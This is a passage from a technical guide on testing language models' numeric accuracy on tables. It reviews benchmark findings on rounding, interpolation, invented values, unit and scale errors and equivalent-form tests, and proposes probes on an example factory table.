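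Daloopa asked 500 such questions to test its own retrieval product against general chatbots. It put 76 of ChatGPT's 179 errors in a category for rounding and formatting. That category also includes wrong signs and misplaced decimal points or separators, so the number of rounding errors is unknown.

Daloopa also reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 31.4% on exact match and 67.5% within 1%, and interprets the increase as a sign that many misses were rounding, formatting or unit errors. Much of the increase seems to come instead from leaving unanswered questions out of the tolerance scores. Claude gave no usable answer to 159 of the 500 questions, so it could have scored at most 68.2% with all questions counted, but Daloopa reports 86.3% within 20%. The tolerance scores must therefore exclude at least some of the unanswered questions. Of the questions Claude answered, it got about half exactly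 right (46% from these counts, 53% according to Daloopa), so the real gain from allowing a 1% error is roughly 15 to 21 points rather than 36.

The way accuracy rises with tolerance can still help to separate rounding from estimation. Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation*, gave 18 models yearly figures from published line charts, written as JSON with the year as the key. The models had to reply with a number and no working. Some of their results on calculation tasks were:

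| Task | Model | Exact match | Within 1% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two years | GPT-4-turbo | 34% | 92% | 92% |
| Average of the whole series | OpenAI o1 | 12% | 99% | 100% |
| Average of the whole series | GPT-4o | 0% | 30% | 74% |

For GPT-4-turbo and o1, almost every answer that passed with a 5% tolerance also passed at 1%. This would happen if the model's answer and the answer key differed only in their number of decimal places. GPT-4o's accuracy kept rising as the tolerance grew, which looks more like estimation. This may be because it had no room to write out the calculation, whereas o1 reasons before it replies. Arai and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a 1% tolerance is wide enough to hide other small errors. The questions also required calculation, so the results don't show how often a model rounds a value it only has to copy.

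### Rounding too early

Rounding does more damage in the middle of a calculation than at the end. Suppose the question is by what percentage Boyle's revenue exceeded Arden's in 2025Q3, in the factory table from the first section. The recorded figures, 48,371.2 and 48,317.6 thousand euros, give 0.11%. A model that first converts both revenues to millions of euros with one decimal place gets:

(48.4 − 48.3) / 48.3 = 0.21%

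Rounding changed each revenue by less than 0.06% but nearly doubled the answer. When a model rounds two values to the nearest u, each can be off by up to u/2, so their difference can be off by up to u. Here u is 100 thousand euros, and the true difference is only 53.6 thousand.

Repeated multiplication also magnifies rounding. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, in *The ORCA Benchmark*, gave five chatbots 500 everyday calculation problems in October 2025, without tables. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the answer key. One problem asked what $50,000 grows to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly:

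50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)^78 = $53,892.27

DeepSeek V3.2 answered $53,890.45, which the researchers classed as a precision or rounding issue. No rounding of the correct balance gives that figure, so any rounding must have happened earlier in the calculation. For example, shortening the weekly rate from 0.00096154 to 0.000961 gives $53,890.00, which is off by a similar amount but doesn't match DeepSeek's answer.

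Herambourg and colleagues attribute 35% of all errors to rounding, but the figure is hard to use because their rounding category includes faulty unit conversions. It also doesn't measure unrequested rounding of the final answer, because when a chatbot gave too few decimals, the researchers asked it once for more before scoring.

### Interpolated values

Models can interpolate when asked to. In one task set by Arai and colleagues, a marker replaced one value in a series, and the model had to fill the gap by linear interpolation between the points on either side. GPT-4o came within 5% of the correct result 90% of the time, and o1 always did. These results show that a model that has failed to find a cell could easily produce such an estimate instead. They are not evidence that a model will interpolate when the user wants a recorded value, because the task asked for interpolation.

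The same study found that limiting a question to a range of years makes it harder. GPT-4o found the maximum of a whole series 100% of the time, but the maximum between two given years only 76%. For the minimum, its accuracy fell from 99% to 70%. o1 lost only 3 or 4 percentage points on each. With a range, the model has to select the right years before it compares their values.

Arai and colleagues did not sort the wrong answers by cause, so the drop could come from misread years, faulty comparisons or invented values. They print one failure in full, from a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. That model listed 1.70 among the values in the range and then named 0.76 as the maximum. Since 0.76 was also on its list, the model chose the wrong recorded value and did not interpolate.

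Arai and colleagues' results for averages within a range look suspect. o1 correctly averaged whole series 100% of the time and summed values within a range 90% of the time, but it correctly averaged values within a range only 23% of the time. The much weaker Llama-2-7B scored 30% on that task, and none of the 18 models scored above 31%. In 20 wrong answers from the small DeepSeek-trained model, they found that it had selected the wrong values, but this doesn't explain why o1 could sum a range but not average it. An evaluator who got such a result should check the answer key and the prompt before attributing the errors to the models.

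The numerical errors category in *MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025) sounds closer to what an evaluator needs, but the paper illustrates it with an imperfect guess rather than a misreported value. The benchmark contains 28,136 questions across 25 kinds of table task. The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini sort about 11,000 of its own wrong answers, and it put 1.4% of them, or roughly 150, in this category. Their example, a value that is "close but not precise", comes from data imputation, where the model has to predict the content of a blank cell and the table holds no value to report.

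The 1.4% is also a share of errors on all 25 tasks, including some, such as writing database queries, where a slightly wrong number would rarely be the problem. The sorting of errors into categories isn't very reliable either. Misaligned rows and columns account for 28.3% of errors in one table of results, but table-understanding errors as a whole, which should include them, account for only 25.6% in another.

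MMTU includes plain lookups in tables with at least 50 rows and 50 columns. GPT-5 answered 92.0% of them correctly, but the score doesn't show whether the wrong answers were read from the wrong cell, estimated or invented.

Interpolation is a plausible cause of near misses, but none of these experiments measures how often a model interpolates when the question asks for a recorded value. To measure this, a researcher would need to ask for recorded values that differ clearly from those interpolated from neighbouring entries, and compare each wrong answer with the interpolated value.

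### Values with no source

Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, tested GPT-5.5 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. One task asked for a five-year discounted cash flow analysis, which values a company from its expected future cash. A model used 2025 revenue of $2,949 million, but the company's annual filing gives $2,977 million. The researchers searched the relevant part of the document for "2,94" and did not find it.

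The figure is 0.94% too low, so it would pass a test with a 1% tolerance. Because the model applies growth rates to the starting revenue in this task, every later forecast is also 0.94% too low.

The search for "2,94" makes it unlikely that the model copied the number from that part of the filing, although the search would miss "2949" or "2.949 billion". The model might instead have calculated the number or remembered it from training, and the search can't show which. Shaik and colleagues list invented values among four recurring types of failure, but they don't say which model made this error or how often such errors occurred.

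In *CaTS-Bench*, Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA 1.6, a small open model that accepts images, to describe an index of farm inputs in El Salvador from 2009 to 2018, with and without the underlying numbers. With a line plot and the numbers, it gave the correct peak of 102.48 but placed it in 2018 instead of 2017. With only the plot, it wrote that the index had risen from 90.5 in 2009, a figure the researchers call fabricated. Anyone reading a curve has to estimate, so part of the fault is that the model gave its estimate to one decimal place without a warning. This is a single example from an old model, and a plot without numbers differs from a table with an empty cell.

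In a larger check, the same researchers had a model write 50 captions with background information about each series, including its mean, minimum and maximum, and 50 without it. They judged 49 captions correct with the information and only 5 without it. The errors included wrong statistics and dates as well as invented values, so the results don't show how often the model invented a value. They suggest that, without the information, the model usually wrote something wrong when it could have left the detail out.

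Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues also offer an explanation based on training. After they fine-tuned LLaVA on captions that often stated an average, it gave the average of one series as 99.88, when the true average was 98.93. The original model gave no average. They argue that the training loss treats digits like any other text, so the model does better by always supplying a number than by leaving one out.

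Their results support part of this. After fine-tuning on the same kind of captions, another model, Idefics 2, mentioned an average or similar measure in 95.5% of its captions, up from 14.0%. The share of its averages within 5% of the true value also rose from 46.0% to 85.9%, while LLaVA's barely changed, from 48.8% to 50.0%. So training can teach a model to state a number more often, but whether the number is right depends on the model. Testing the role of the loss would require training the same model on similar captions without averages.

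Tokenisation is also only a possible explanation here. Splitting a number into pieces might make its last digits easier to lose, but none of these studies tests this by changing only the tokeniser.

### Irregular series

In a smooth series such as 10.2, 10.5, 11.0, the midpoint of the two outer values is 10.6, which is within 1% of the recorded 10.5. If the middle value is 17.9 instead, the midpoint is 41% below it, so an interpolated answer is obvious.

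In a longer series, each midpoint should differ from every recorded value so that an interpolated value can't be mistaken for a value from another cell. The series 10.2, 17.9, 11.0, 6.3, 14.8 meets this condition because its midpoints are 10.6, 12.1 and 12.9.

A spike may also change how the model behaves. It could make the cell easier to find, or the model could treat it as a typing error and replace it with a more typical value. The evaluator should therefore pair irregular series with smooth ones that have more digits, such as 10.247, 10.583, 11.006. The midpoint of the outer values is 10.6265, which exact match can distinguish from the recorded 10.583.

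Some invented answers will land on a midpoint by chance. If answers can run from 5.0 to 20.0 in steps of 0.1, a random choice among the 151 possibilities has less than a 1% chance of matching the midpoint exactly. The true chance is higher because a model inventing an answer will probably choose something near the neighbouring values. Still, 10 exact matches among 40 invented answers would be strong evidence of interpolation.

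The evaluator should decide in advance which estimates to compare with the model's answer, such as the midpoint of the adjacent values and the row average. This is because a table of 200 cells contains 19,900 pairs, and if its values have only three digits, almost any answer could be the midpoint of some pair.

### Missing cells

Another probe is to delete a value and ask for it. The evaluator should try this with a null, with an empty cell and with the whole row removed, since a model may handle them differently. The same questions also need versions with the value present:

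| | The model gives a number | The model reports that the value is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Value present | Compare it with the key | False report of a gap |
| Value deleted | Estimate or invention | Correct |

Without the first row, a model that always reported a gap would get a perfect score. Shaik and colleagues describe a model that wrongly reported a gap, entering "N/A" for the previous year's figures although the document clearly stated them.

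The model must not be able to recover the deleted value. If the table still shows an annual total and the other three quarters, the model can calculate the missing quarter by subtraction, and it would be correct to present the result as a calculation. With real public data, the model may also reproduce the value from its training data. Invented data without totals avoids both problems.

It helps to ask each question twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to reply "not recorded" if the table has no value. If the model reports gaps only when it has the instruction, users who ask plain questions will still receive made-up numbers. The evaluator should also count openly labelled estimates separately from unlabelled ones. A user who reads "not recorded, but the neighbouring months suggest about 10.6" knows that the table has a gap, which they could not tell from "10.6" alone.

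### Digits and precision

To test for unrequested rounding, the evaluator can lengthen one value from 17.9 to 17.94, 17.936 and 17.93628 and leave the rest of the table unchanged. If the model answers 17.94 when the table holds 17.93628, it has rounded. If it answers 17.93682, it has probably swapped two digits while copying. Digits before the decimal point need a separate test, because adding them changes the size of the number as well as its length.

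The evaluator should also ask for the recorded value and the rounded value in separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence the other. A value of 48349.7 works well:

| Instruction | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the value exactly as recorded | 48349.7 | 48350 | Unrequested rounding |
| Round the value to the nearest hundred | 48300 | 48349.7 | The model ignored the request to round |
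| Round the value to the nearest hundred | 48300 | 48400 | The model rounded twice, first to 48350 |

A third version can ask for the value without mentioning precision, as most users would. Whether 48350 is acceptable then depends on the precision the answer key requires. If a model copies the value correctly when asked to but rounds it in this third version, it can read the cell, and a clearer instruction may fix the problem.

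To detect early rounding, the evaluator needs calculations in which rounding the inputs recognisably changes the result, such as from 0.11% to 0.21% for the two factories. Asking the model to list its inputs makes the cause easier to find. If it lists 48,371.2 and 48,317.6 but still answers 0.21%, it read both cells correctly and the error came later.

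## Testing units and scales

A model that copies every digit of Arden's 48,317.6 correctly is still wrong by a factor of 1,000 if it reports euros when the table is in thousands of euros. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) measured how often such errors pass an automatic check. Ten open models with roughly 7 to 21 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions about recent filings by 45 large US companies. For each question, the model received three pages and had to return a value, its scale, the page number and an exact quotation containing the number. A program then checked that the quotation was genuine and contained the value.

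Across the ten models, 944 wrong values passed every check. Of these, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from a different period or column of the correct line, and 13% were the wrong item. The undetected scale and unit errors made up about 6% of all answers to questions that had an answer. A quotation check stops many misreadings, but it can't stop a scale error, because the digits are on the page.

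Nandula used fixed rules to sort the errors into categories and did not carry out a planned manual review of them. For 30 questions, the page with the answer did not state the units, but excluding those questions lowers the share only to 54%. Accuracy was 50.5% on questions about units and per-share amounts, compared with 79.2% on current-period figures from the main financial statements.

### Where a table keeps its units

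A unit is often some distance from the number it belongs to, and each placement creates its own way to miss it:

| Placement | Example | How a model can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Column header | "Revenue (thousand EUR)" | The header is many rows above the value, or the model takes the unit from another column |
| Caption | "In millions, except per-share data" | The model ignores the caption, or applies it to the per-share figures too |
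| Footnote | "* in thousand USD" | The asterisk disappears in serialisation, or the model never connects it to the note below the table |
| Separate JSON field | "metadata": {"revenue": "thousand EUR"} | The software passes on only the rows, or the model reads only the record it needs |
| Inside the cell | "1.92 GWh" | The software keeps only the number, or the next cell uses a different prefix |

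In some of these cases the model never receives the unit. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) examined a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. Some of the report's tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), and the unit is given on a line above the figures. That line was a median of 13 lines above the figure and at most 143.

Software often cuts a document of this length into chunks and gives the model only the chunks that seem relevant to the question. When Tamang and colleagues cut the report into chunks of 800 characters, 67.4% of the chunks with figures in them had no unit. No reader could tell from such a chunk whether a figure was in lakh or crore, which differ by a factor of 100. Larger chunks helped, and so did copying the relevant header into every chunk. With chunks of 2,000 characters, copying the header reduced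 the share without a unit from 18.0% to 0.3%. These percentages describe a single document, but copying the header should work for any table whose header software can recognise.

Serialisation can also change the scale. In the same report, the program that converted the PDF to text moved some decimal points into the row below, so that an interest rate of 11.00% became 1100. Only 0.09% of the rows with numbers contained an error of this size, but a model that copied such a row faithfully would be blamed for the error. Before counting a unit error against a model, an evaluator should check that the model's input contained the right number and unit.

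### Kinds of unit error

The factory table can illustrate most kinds of unit error. The last row uses an invented profit margin:

| Error | Question | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped unit | Arden's revenue, 2025Q3 | 48,317.6 | 48,317.6 thousand EUR |
| Wrong label on the right digits | Arden's revenue, 2025Q3 | 48,317.6 thousand USD | 48,317.6 thousand EUR |
| Missed conversion | Arden's energy use in MWh | 1.92 MWh | 1,920 MWh |
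| Doubled conversion | Arden's energy use in MWh | 1,920,000 MWh | 1,920 MWh |
| Percent for percentage points | Change in a margin that rose from 4% to 5% | A rise of 1% | A rise of 1 percentage point, or 25% |

A scale error is an answer that is wrong by a power of ten because the model dropped, misread or repeated a multiplier. The missed and doubled conversions in the table are scale errors, and so is a wrong label such as "48,317.6 million EUR". Other unit errors change the answer by a factor that isn't a power of ten. Writing dollars for euros changes the amount by the exchange rate, and forgetting to convert minutes to hours makes the answer 60 times too large.

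A model that answers "1.92 MWh" may have failed to convert the number or may have miscopied the cell's unit prefix, and only its working can show which error it made.

Published accounts of scale errors can be unclear about units. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) describes a model that found the right number in a financial document but missed the words "in millions", and says the answer was off by a factor of 1,000. If the answer was in plain dollars, it was a million times too small. The factor of 1,000 appears only when a figure in millions, such as 5,300, is compared with the same amount in billions, 5.3, and the units are ignored.

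A program that checks for scale errors can miss one if the answer has been rounded. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) found that smaller models, with about 35 billion parameters, often extracted the right amounts and then misplaced the decimal point when converting them to units of 10,000 yuan. One answer was −1936.82 instead of −19368.16. Multiplying the answer by ten gives −19368.2, so a search for exact powers of ten would miss this error. The program has to allow for rounding, based on the number of digits in the answer.

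Percentage-point errors need their own category. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, whereas a percentage change is relative to the starting value. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on US company filings, groups percentage-point errors with small rounding errors and counts unit and scale errors separately. If a margin grew from 4% to 5% and a model called it "a rise of 1%", that grouping would put the mistake in the same category as an error in the last decimal place, even though the margin grew by 25%.

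### The same quantity in different forms

An equivalent-form test asks the same question with the same quantities written differently and checks that the answer does not change. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, ran a large test of this kind with short word problems. A program generated 3,600 problems from six templates, such as adding two volumes or finding the total length of several boards. It then rewrote every problem in one or more of five ways, with 1,000 rewritten prompts for each way:

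| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Decimal or fraction | 0.5 and 1/2 |
| Plain or scientific notation | 8230 and 8.23 × 10³ |
| Percentage or decimal | 25% and 0.25 |
| Digits or words | 12 and twelve |
| Larger or smaller unit | 2 m and 200 cm |

The originals and the 5,000 rewritten versions make 8,600 prompts. The program stored every answer as an exact fraction (e.g. 363/10 for 36.3 metres) and used only exact conversion factors, so rounding in the answer key could not cause a mismatch. In the unit versions, only the quantities in the problem changed. The question still asked for the answer in the original unit, so the model had to convert.

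Atta-Duncan scored each problem in two ways. If z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on are the model's answers to the different versions of a problem, and y is the key, then:

- The answers are correct if z₁ = z₂ = z₃ = … = y.
- The answers are invariant if z₁ = z₂ = z₃ = …, whether or not they equal y.

If the correct answer is 36.3 metres, a model that answers 36.3, 36.3 and 3,630 fails on both invariance and correctness, because its third answer differs from the others and is wrong. A model that answers 3.63 every time is invariant but wrong. If the grader can't read one of the answers, the problem counts as a failure on both measures.

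The study describes its subjects as five systems, but they are four open models, because it ran Qwen3.5-9B at two levels of compression (Q4 and the less compressed Q8). These are the results after a correction to the grading, explained below:

| System | Original version correct | All versions correct | All versions the same | Unit versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
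| Qwen3.5-9B (Q4) | 99.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Q8) | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 69.9% |

The two middle columns are nearly identical because the models were consistently wrong on at most 0.3% of problems. The two measures could differ more on tables, since a model might read the same wrong cell every time.

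All five systems would have looked nearly perfect on a test with only the original versions. The Qwen models handled units well but lost 6 to 8 points when decimals became fractions, while Mistral Small 4 lost 9 points on fractions and 28 on units, down from 98.0% on the original versions of the same unit problems.

Of Mistral's 301 wrong answers to the unit versions, 265 differed from the key by an exact power of ten. One of these was to a question about the total length, in metres, of 11 boards that are each 330 centimetres long. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but gave its answer as 3,630 metres.

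Atta-Duncan suggests that the model often carried a number over from the smaller unit in this way, but the error sizes only partly support this. There were 96 errors by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000. The problems used centimetres for metres, metres for kilometres and millilitres for litres, so the only conversion factors were 100 and 1,000. A number carried over unchanged can't be off by a factor of 10, so those 96 answers look more like conversions with a misplaced decimal point.

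The errors also depended heavily on the type of problem:

| Template | Unit versions | Correct | Power-of-ten errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two volumes | 200 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Difference between two distances | 200 | 93.5% | 12 |
| Total of several equal lengths | 300 | 44.3% | 158 |
| Part of a container's capacity | 300 | 61.0% | 95 |

The overall 69.9% is therefore an average that depends on this particular mixture. Mistral's answers also left little room to write out a conversion. Their median length on the unit versions was 11 tokens, compared with 168 to 205 for the Qwen models. Atta-Duncan had switched off the reasoning modes of both model families and did not test whether longer answers would have helped. Nandula found that all five models that offered reasoning produced fewer wrong values that passed the checks when they used it, although that count includes misread columns as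 well as scale errors.

Disagreement between forms was a poor sign that an individual answer was wrong. On 120 of the problems, Atta-Duncan asked for each answer three times in different forms and took the majority answer. Across all systems and settings, the three answers disagreed 122 times, but the final answer was wrong in only one of those cases. Usually one form had caused an error and the other two had produced the correct answer. An equivalent-form test can find a model's weaknesses before anyone uses it, but a user who treated every disagreement as an error would mostly get false alarms.

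### A parser that rejected correct answers

In the same study's first round of grading, the systems scored between 0.5% and 34.7% on problems with scientific notation. Nearly all of the failures came from the parser, the program that extracts the number from a response.

Each prompt asked for a last line with the word FINAL, a number and a unit, but did not say how to write the number. The parser accepted whole numbers, decimals, fractions and computer notation such as 1.494e4. It rejected forms such as 1.494 × 10^4, a notation the models often copied from the question.

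Atta-Duncan then audited the rejected responses with three fixed rules: remove bold and similar formatting, ignore capitalisation in the word FINAL, and rewrite forms such as 1.494 × 10^4 as 1.494e4. The same parser then read the responses again. The grading used no language model, and the rules did not search the rest of the response for a correct number.

| System | Correct before the audit | Correct after | Answers recovered, of 1,000 |
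|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.7% | 98.5% | 638 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Q4) | 14.5% | 90.2% | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Q8) | 22.6% | 88.6% | 660 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 98.8% | 971 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5% | 99.6% | 991 |

Mistral went from the worst score to the best. Most of the remaining failures of the two Qwen3.5-9B systems were responses that reached the 1,024-token limit. Without those responses, their scores would be 98.6% and 99.6%.

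The audit did not change Mistral's 69.9% on units, because the parser could read "3630 meters". A format check can therefore reject correct answers and accept wrong ones in the same experiment. An evaluator can guard against rejecting correct answers by telling the model which number formats are acceptable and reading a sample of rejected answers before reporting a score.

### From word problems to tables

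In these problems the quantities were in the question, and the model had no table to search. To adapt the design, an evaluator can keep the question fixed and change how the table writes the value. For example, the question might be "What was Arden's energy use in 2025Q3, in MWh?", with an exact key of 1,920:

| Arden's energy in the table | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 GWh | 1,920 | 1.92 | 1,875 |
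| 1,920 MWh | 1,920 | 1,920 | 1,875 |
| 1,920,000 kWh | 1,920 | 1,920,000 | 1,875 |

Model A is correct and invariant. Model B is neither, because it copies the number without applying the prefix, but it would have scored perfectly on a test with only the middle row. Model C is invariant but wrong, because it reads Boyle's row every time. Comparing the versions therefore helps to distinguish a unit error from a wrong-cell error, which a single question may not do.

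Versions of a test table should differ in only one way, such as the unit. If the evaluator changes the unit and also reorders the rows or moves the unit into the header, a difference in accuracy could have several causes. Values should convert without rounding, and the grader should compare them as exact fractions or decimals, because binary floating-point numbers can make equal quantities look slightly different.

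A lookup with a conversion tests only one quantity at a time. Comparing two quantities adds another source of error, because models seem to treat the number and the unit as separate cues (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*). The grader must also accept equivalent answers, as the one in *FinRetrieval* (2026) accepts 13.359 million for 13,359 thousand.

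### Earlier tests of scales and conversions

Researchers scored the scale separately from the number before chatbots became common. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions about tables and text from 182 financial reports. Each numerical answer has a separate scale field, which can be none, thousand, million, billion or percent. For Microsoft's 2018 revenue excluding devices, the number is 110,360 − 5,134 = 105,226, and the scale, million, comes from the words "(in millions)" in the table's first header row. The paper's model used one component to find and calculate the number and another to choose the scale.

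*Answering Numerical Reasoning Questions in Table-Text Hybrid Contents* (2022) reports that the scale component was fairly accurate, with 93.5% of the development questions and 92.2% of the test questions right. When the paper's own, newer model was given the correct scale for every question, its final score improved only slightly, so most of its remaining errors must have come from something other than scale.

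*TAT-LLM* (2024) kept the two fields when it trained a language model on the same kind of question. The arrangement is still useful because an evaluator can see at once whether the number or the scale was wrong. But the five options do not cover the currency, units of 10,000 yuan, or the difference between a percentage and percentage points.

Other researchers tested conversions without tables. Park, Ryu and Choi (2022), in *Do Language Models Understand Measurements?*, asked four early language models whether pairs such as 3.5 g and 3500 mg were the same or different, and the best was right 73% of the time. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *NUMCoT*, wrote parallel questions in Chinese and English at three levels of difficulty:

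- Easy questions convert one unit, such as 856 grams to milligrams.
- Medium questions combine two units first, such as 738 seconds and 5 milliseconds, in milliseconds.
- Hard questions add or subtract as well, such as 4 days 387 hours plus 81 days, in days and hours.

The version of ChatGPT available at the time answered 48.0% of the English questions correctly when asked directly and 77.3% when told to think step by step. With worked examples in the prompt, it scored 79.7%, but adding the necessary ratios between units lowered that to 76.0%, so applying the ratios seems to have been harder than knowing them. This gives reason to doubt Xu and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle to remember the ratios.

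*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 newer models by giving them the start of a correct solution. In one version, the solution changed units partway through, such as from 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds. Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2%, and GPT 5.2's fell from 99% to 91%. The models often continued in the new unit without comment.

The true effect may be smaller. Each comparison used only 100 problems, and just two of the 13 drops were statistically significant. Some questions, such as "How long will it take?", also didn't name a unit, so a correct answer in seconds might not match the answer key. A table test avoids this problem by naming the unit in every question that requires a conversion.

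Language can also affect the scale. Xu and colleagues point out that English names large numbers in steps of three digits and Chinese in steps of four. ChatGPT converted 98% of their medium-difficulty numbers into English words correctly, but only 68% into Chinese. Japanese also uses steps of four. Its word for 100 million is *oku*, so 7.6 billion yen is 76 *oku*. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions about invented companies and products, and report that models often wrote "760 million yen" where the correct answer was 7.6 billion. They call this a Japanese-specific error but don't say how many models made it or how often. The mismatch between the two systems would explain a tenfold error, though they did not test this.

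The same benchmark includes a less serious error that looks similar, in which the model gives the correct amount but not in the requested unit. When a question asked for a data capacity in gigabytes, some models answered "500 MB", and the grader marked this wrong because the key was 0.5 GB. Itai and colleagues suggest fixing this with a clearer prompt. An evaluator should record it separately from a wrong amount, because "500 MB" might break a program that expects gigabytes but would not mislead a person.

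### Leaving the conversion to code

If models find the right number but convert it unreliably, a program can do the conversion. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, describe how they arrived at this solution. Their system reads physics papers and extracts limits on how strongly dark matter could interact with ordinary matter. Most papers publish these limits as curves, but one may plot the interaction strength, another its square and a third its inverse.

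In an early version, the language model and a program split the conversions. Sometimes both converted a value, and sometimes neither did. For a paper that plotted the square of the interaction strength, this produced an error of about 8 powers of ten, even though the model had read the curve correctly. If the strength is 10⁻⁸, its square is 10⁻¹⁶, so omitting the square root makes the result 100 million times too small.

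The revised system divides the work as follows:

1. The model returns the values exactly as plotted.
2. It names the quantity and unit that those values represent.
3. A program looks up the approved conversion and applies it once.
4. The program checks that the values are a plausible size for the quantity the model named.

The error for that paper fell to 0.04 powers of ten, or about 10%. The plausibility check handles cases where the model converts values despite its instructions. For another paper, the model labeled its values as squared, but they were far too large to be squares, so the program skipped the square root and avoided an error of 6 powers of ten. When a paper used a quantity with no approved conversion, the system sent it to a person.

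The same steps work for a table. In this Python example, the model has to return the value and unit from the energy column, and the program does the rest:

```python
from fractions import Fraction

TO_MWH = {"kWh": Fraction(1, 1000), "MWh": Fraction(1), "GWh": Fraction(1000)}

def energy_in_mwh(value, unit):
    if unit not in TO_MWH:
        raise ValueError("Unknown unit: ask a person")
    result = Fraction(value) * TO_MWH[unit]
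    if not 500 <= result <= 5000:
        raise ValueError("Implausible size: ask a person")
    return result

energy_in_mwh("1.92", "GWh")  # returns 1920
```

If the model returns "1.92" and "MWh", the result is far below 500 and the program stops. The limits here are invented, and in practice they should come from earlier records. They also need to be narrow enough, because limits of 100 and 10,000 would miss a tenfold error that turned 1,920 into 192. The check can't detect a value from the wrong row, because Boyle's 1,875 MWh is just as plausible.

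The program still relies on the model to report the right unit. Nandula proposes making models quote the column header, the units statement, and the line with the number, so that software can check each one. This proposal is untested, but it addresses the main weakness of the quotation check.

Instead of a system with a fixed list of conversions, Yuan and Ramanathan now use an agent by default, a model that writes and runs its own conversion code for each paper. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as the model, 52.6% of the agent's curves met their standard for accuracy and coverage, compared with 20.9% for the fixed system. For one paper, the fixed system gave the right equation but never applied it, while the agent did. The agent was also better at reading figures, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from conversions. For a table with a few known units, a short list is easier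 to check than new code from a model each time.

### Probes on the example table

Four changes to the factory table test different parts of this process. All the questions are about 2025Q3:

| Change | Question | Correct answer | Informative wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the revenue unit from the metadata to the field name | Arden's revenue in euros | 48,317,600 | 48,317.6 (multiplier ignored); 48,317,600,000 (multiplier applied twice) |
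| Mix GWh and MWh in one column | Total energy use of both plants in MWh | 3,795 | 1,876.92 (1.92 and 1,875 added without conversion) |
| Request another unit | Arden's energy use in gigajoules | 6,912 | 1,920 (converted only to MWh); 533.3 (divided by 3.6 instead of multiplying) |
| Remove the revenue unit | Arden's revenue in euros | The table doesn't give the unit | 48,317.6 or 48,317,600 (the model assumed a unit) |

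For the first probe, the evaluator asks the same question about two versions of the table. In the second version, each record carries its own unit:

```json
{"plant": "Arden", "period": "2025Q3", "revenue_thousand_eur": 48317.6}
```

If the model does better with this version, it probably has trouble connecting the metadata to the record. If it fails on both versions, it may be unable to convert the figure. Asking for the revenue in thousands of euros will help show whether that is the cause.

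The original table mixes GWh and MWh, so the second probe needs a control version with both values in MWh. Asking for the sum makes a unit error easy to recognise, but the model could also add incorrectly. Asking for each plant's energy use separately shows which value the model failed to convert. A harder version puts "MWh" in the field name but leaves one cell as "1.92 GWh", contradicting the label.

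The third probe uses gigajoules because one megawatt-hour is 3.6 gigajoules. When every conversion factor is a power of ten, converting twice and misreading a prefix can give the same wrong number. A factor of 3.6 makes a repeated conversion easier to identify. For example, multiplying 1,920 by 3.6 twice gives 24,883.2. The prompt should state the factor in one version and omit it in another, to distinguish a model that doesn't know the factor from one that fails to apply it.

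For the last probe, the evaluator has to remove the currency and the multiplier together, and check that no other field or note reveals them. Deleting only the word "thousand" leaves "EUR", and a reader would then be right to report 48,317.6 euros. A model that answers "48,317.6, but the table gives no unit" has done as well as the data allow. If it adds "probably thousands of euros, given the size of the plant", the user can see that this part is a guess.

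## Testing comparisons between quantities

A model can quote the energy use of two factories correctly, with the right units, and still name the wrong one as the larger user. Questions about a maximum, a ranking, a threshold or a filter depend on comparing quantities. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, describe finding a maximum as a series of comparisons with one number held in memory. A filter compares every row with a threshold, and a ranking has to put every pair in the right order. A model doesn't have to make these comparisons one by one, but its answer has to agree with them.

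Suppose Arden used 1.92 GWh, Boyle 1,875 MWh, Corley 1.70 GWh and Denby 1,640 MWh. A model wrongly takes Boyle's figure to be larger than Arden's and gets every other comparison right:

| Question | Correct answer | Answer after one wrong comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which plant used the most energy? | Arden | Boyle |
| Rank the plants from highest to lowest | Arden, Boyle, Corley, Denby | Boyle, Arden, Corley, Denby |
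| Which plants used at least as much as Arden, including Arden? | Arden | Arden, Boyle |
| How much energy did those plants use in total? | 1,920 MWh | 3,795 MWh |

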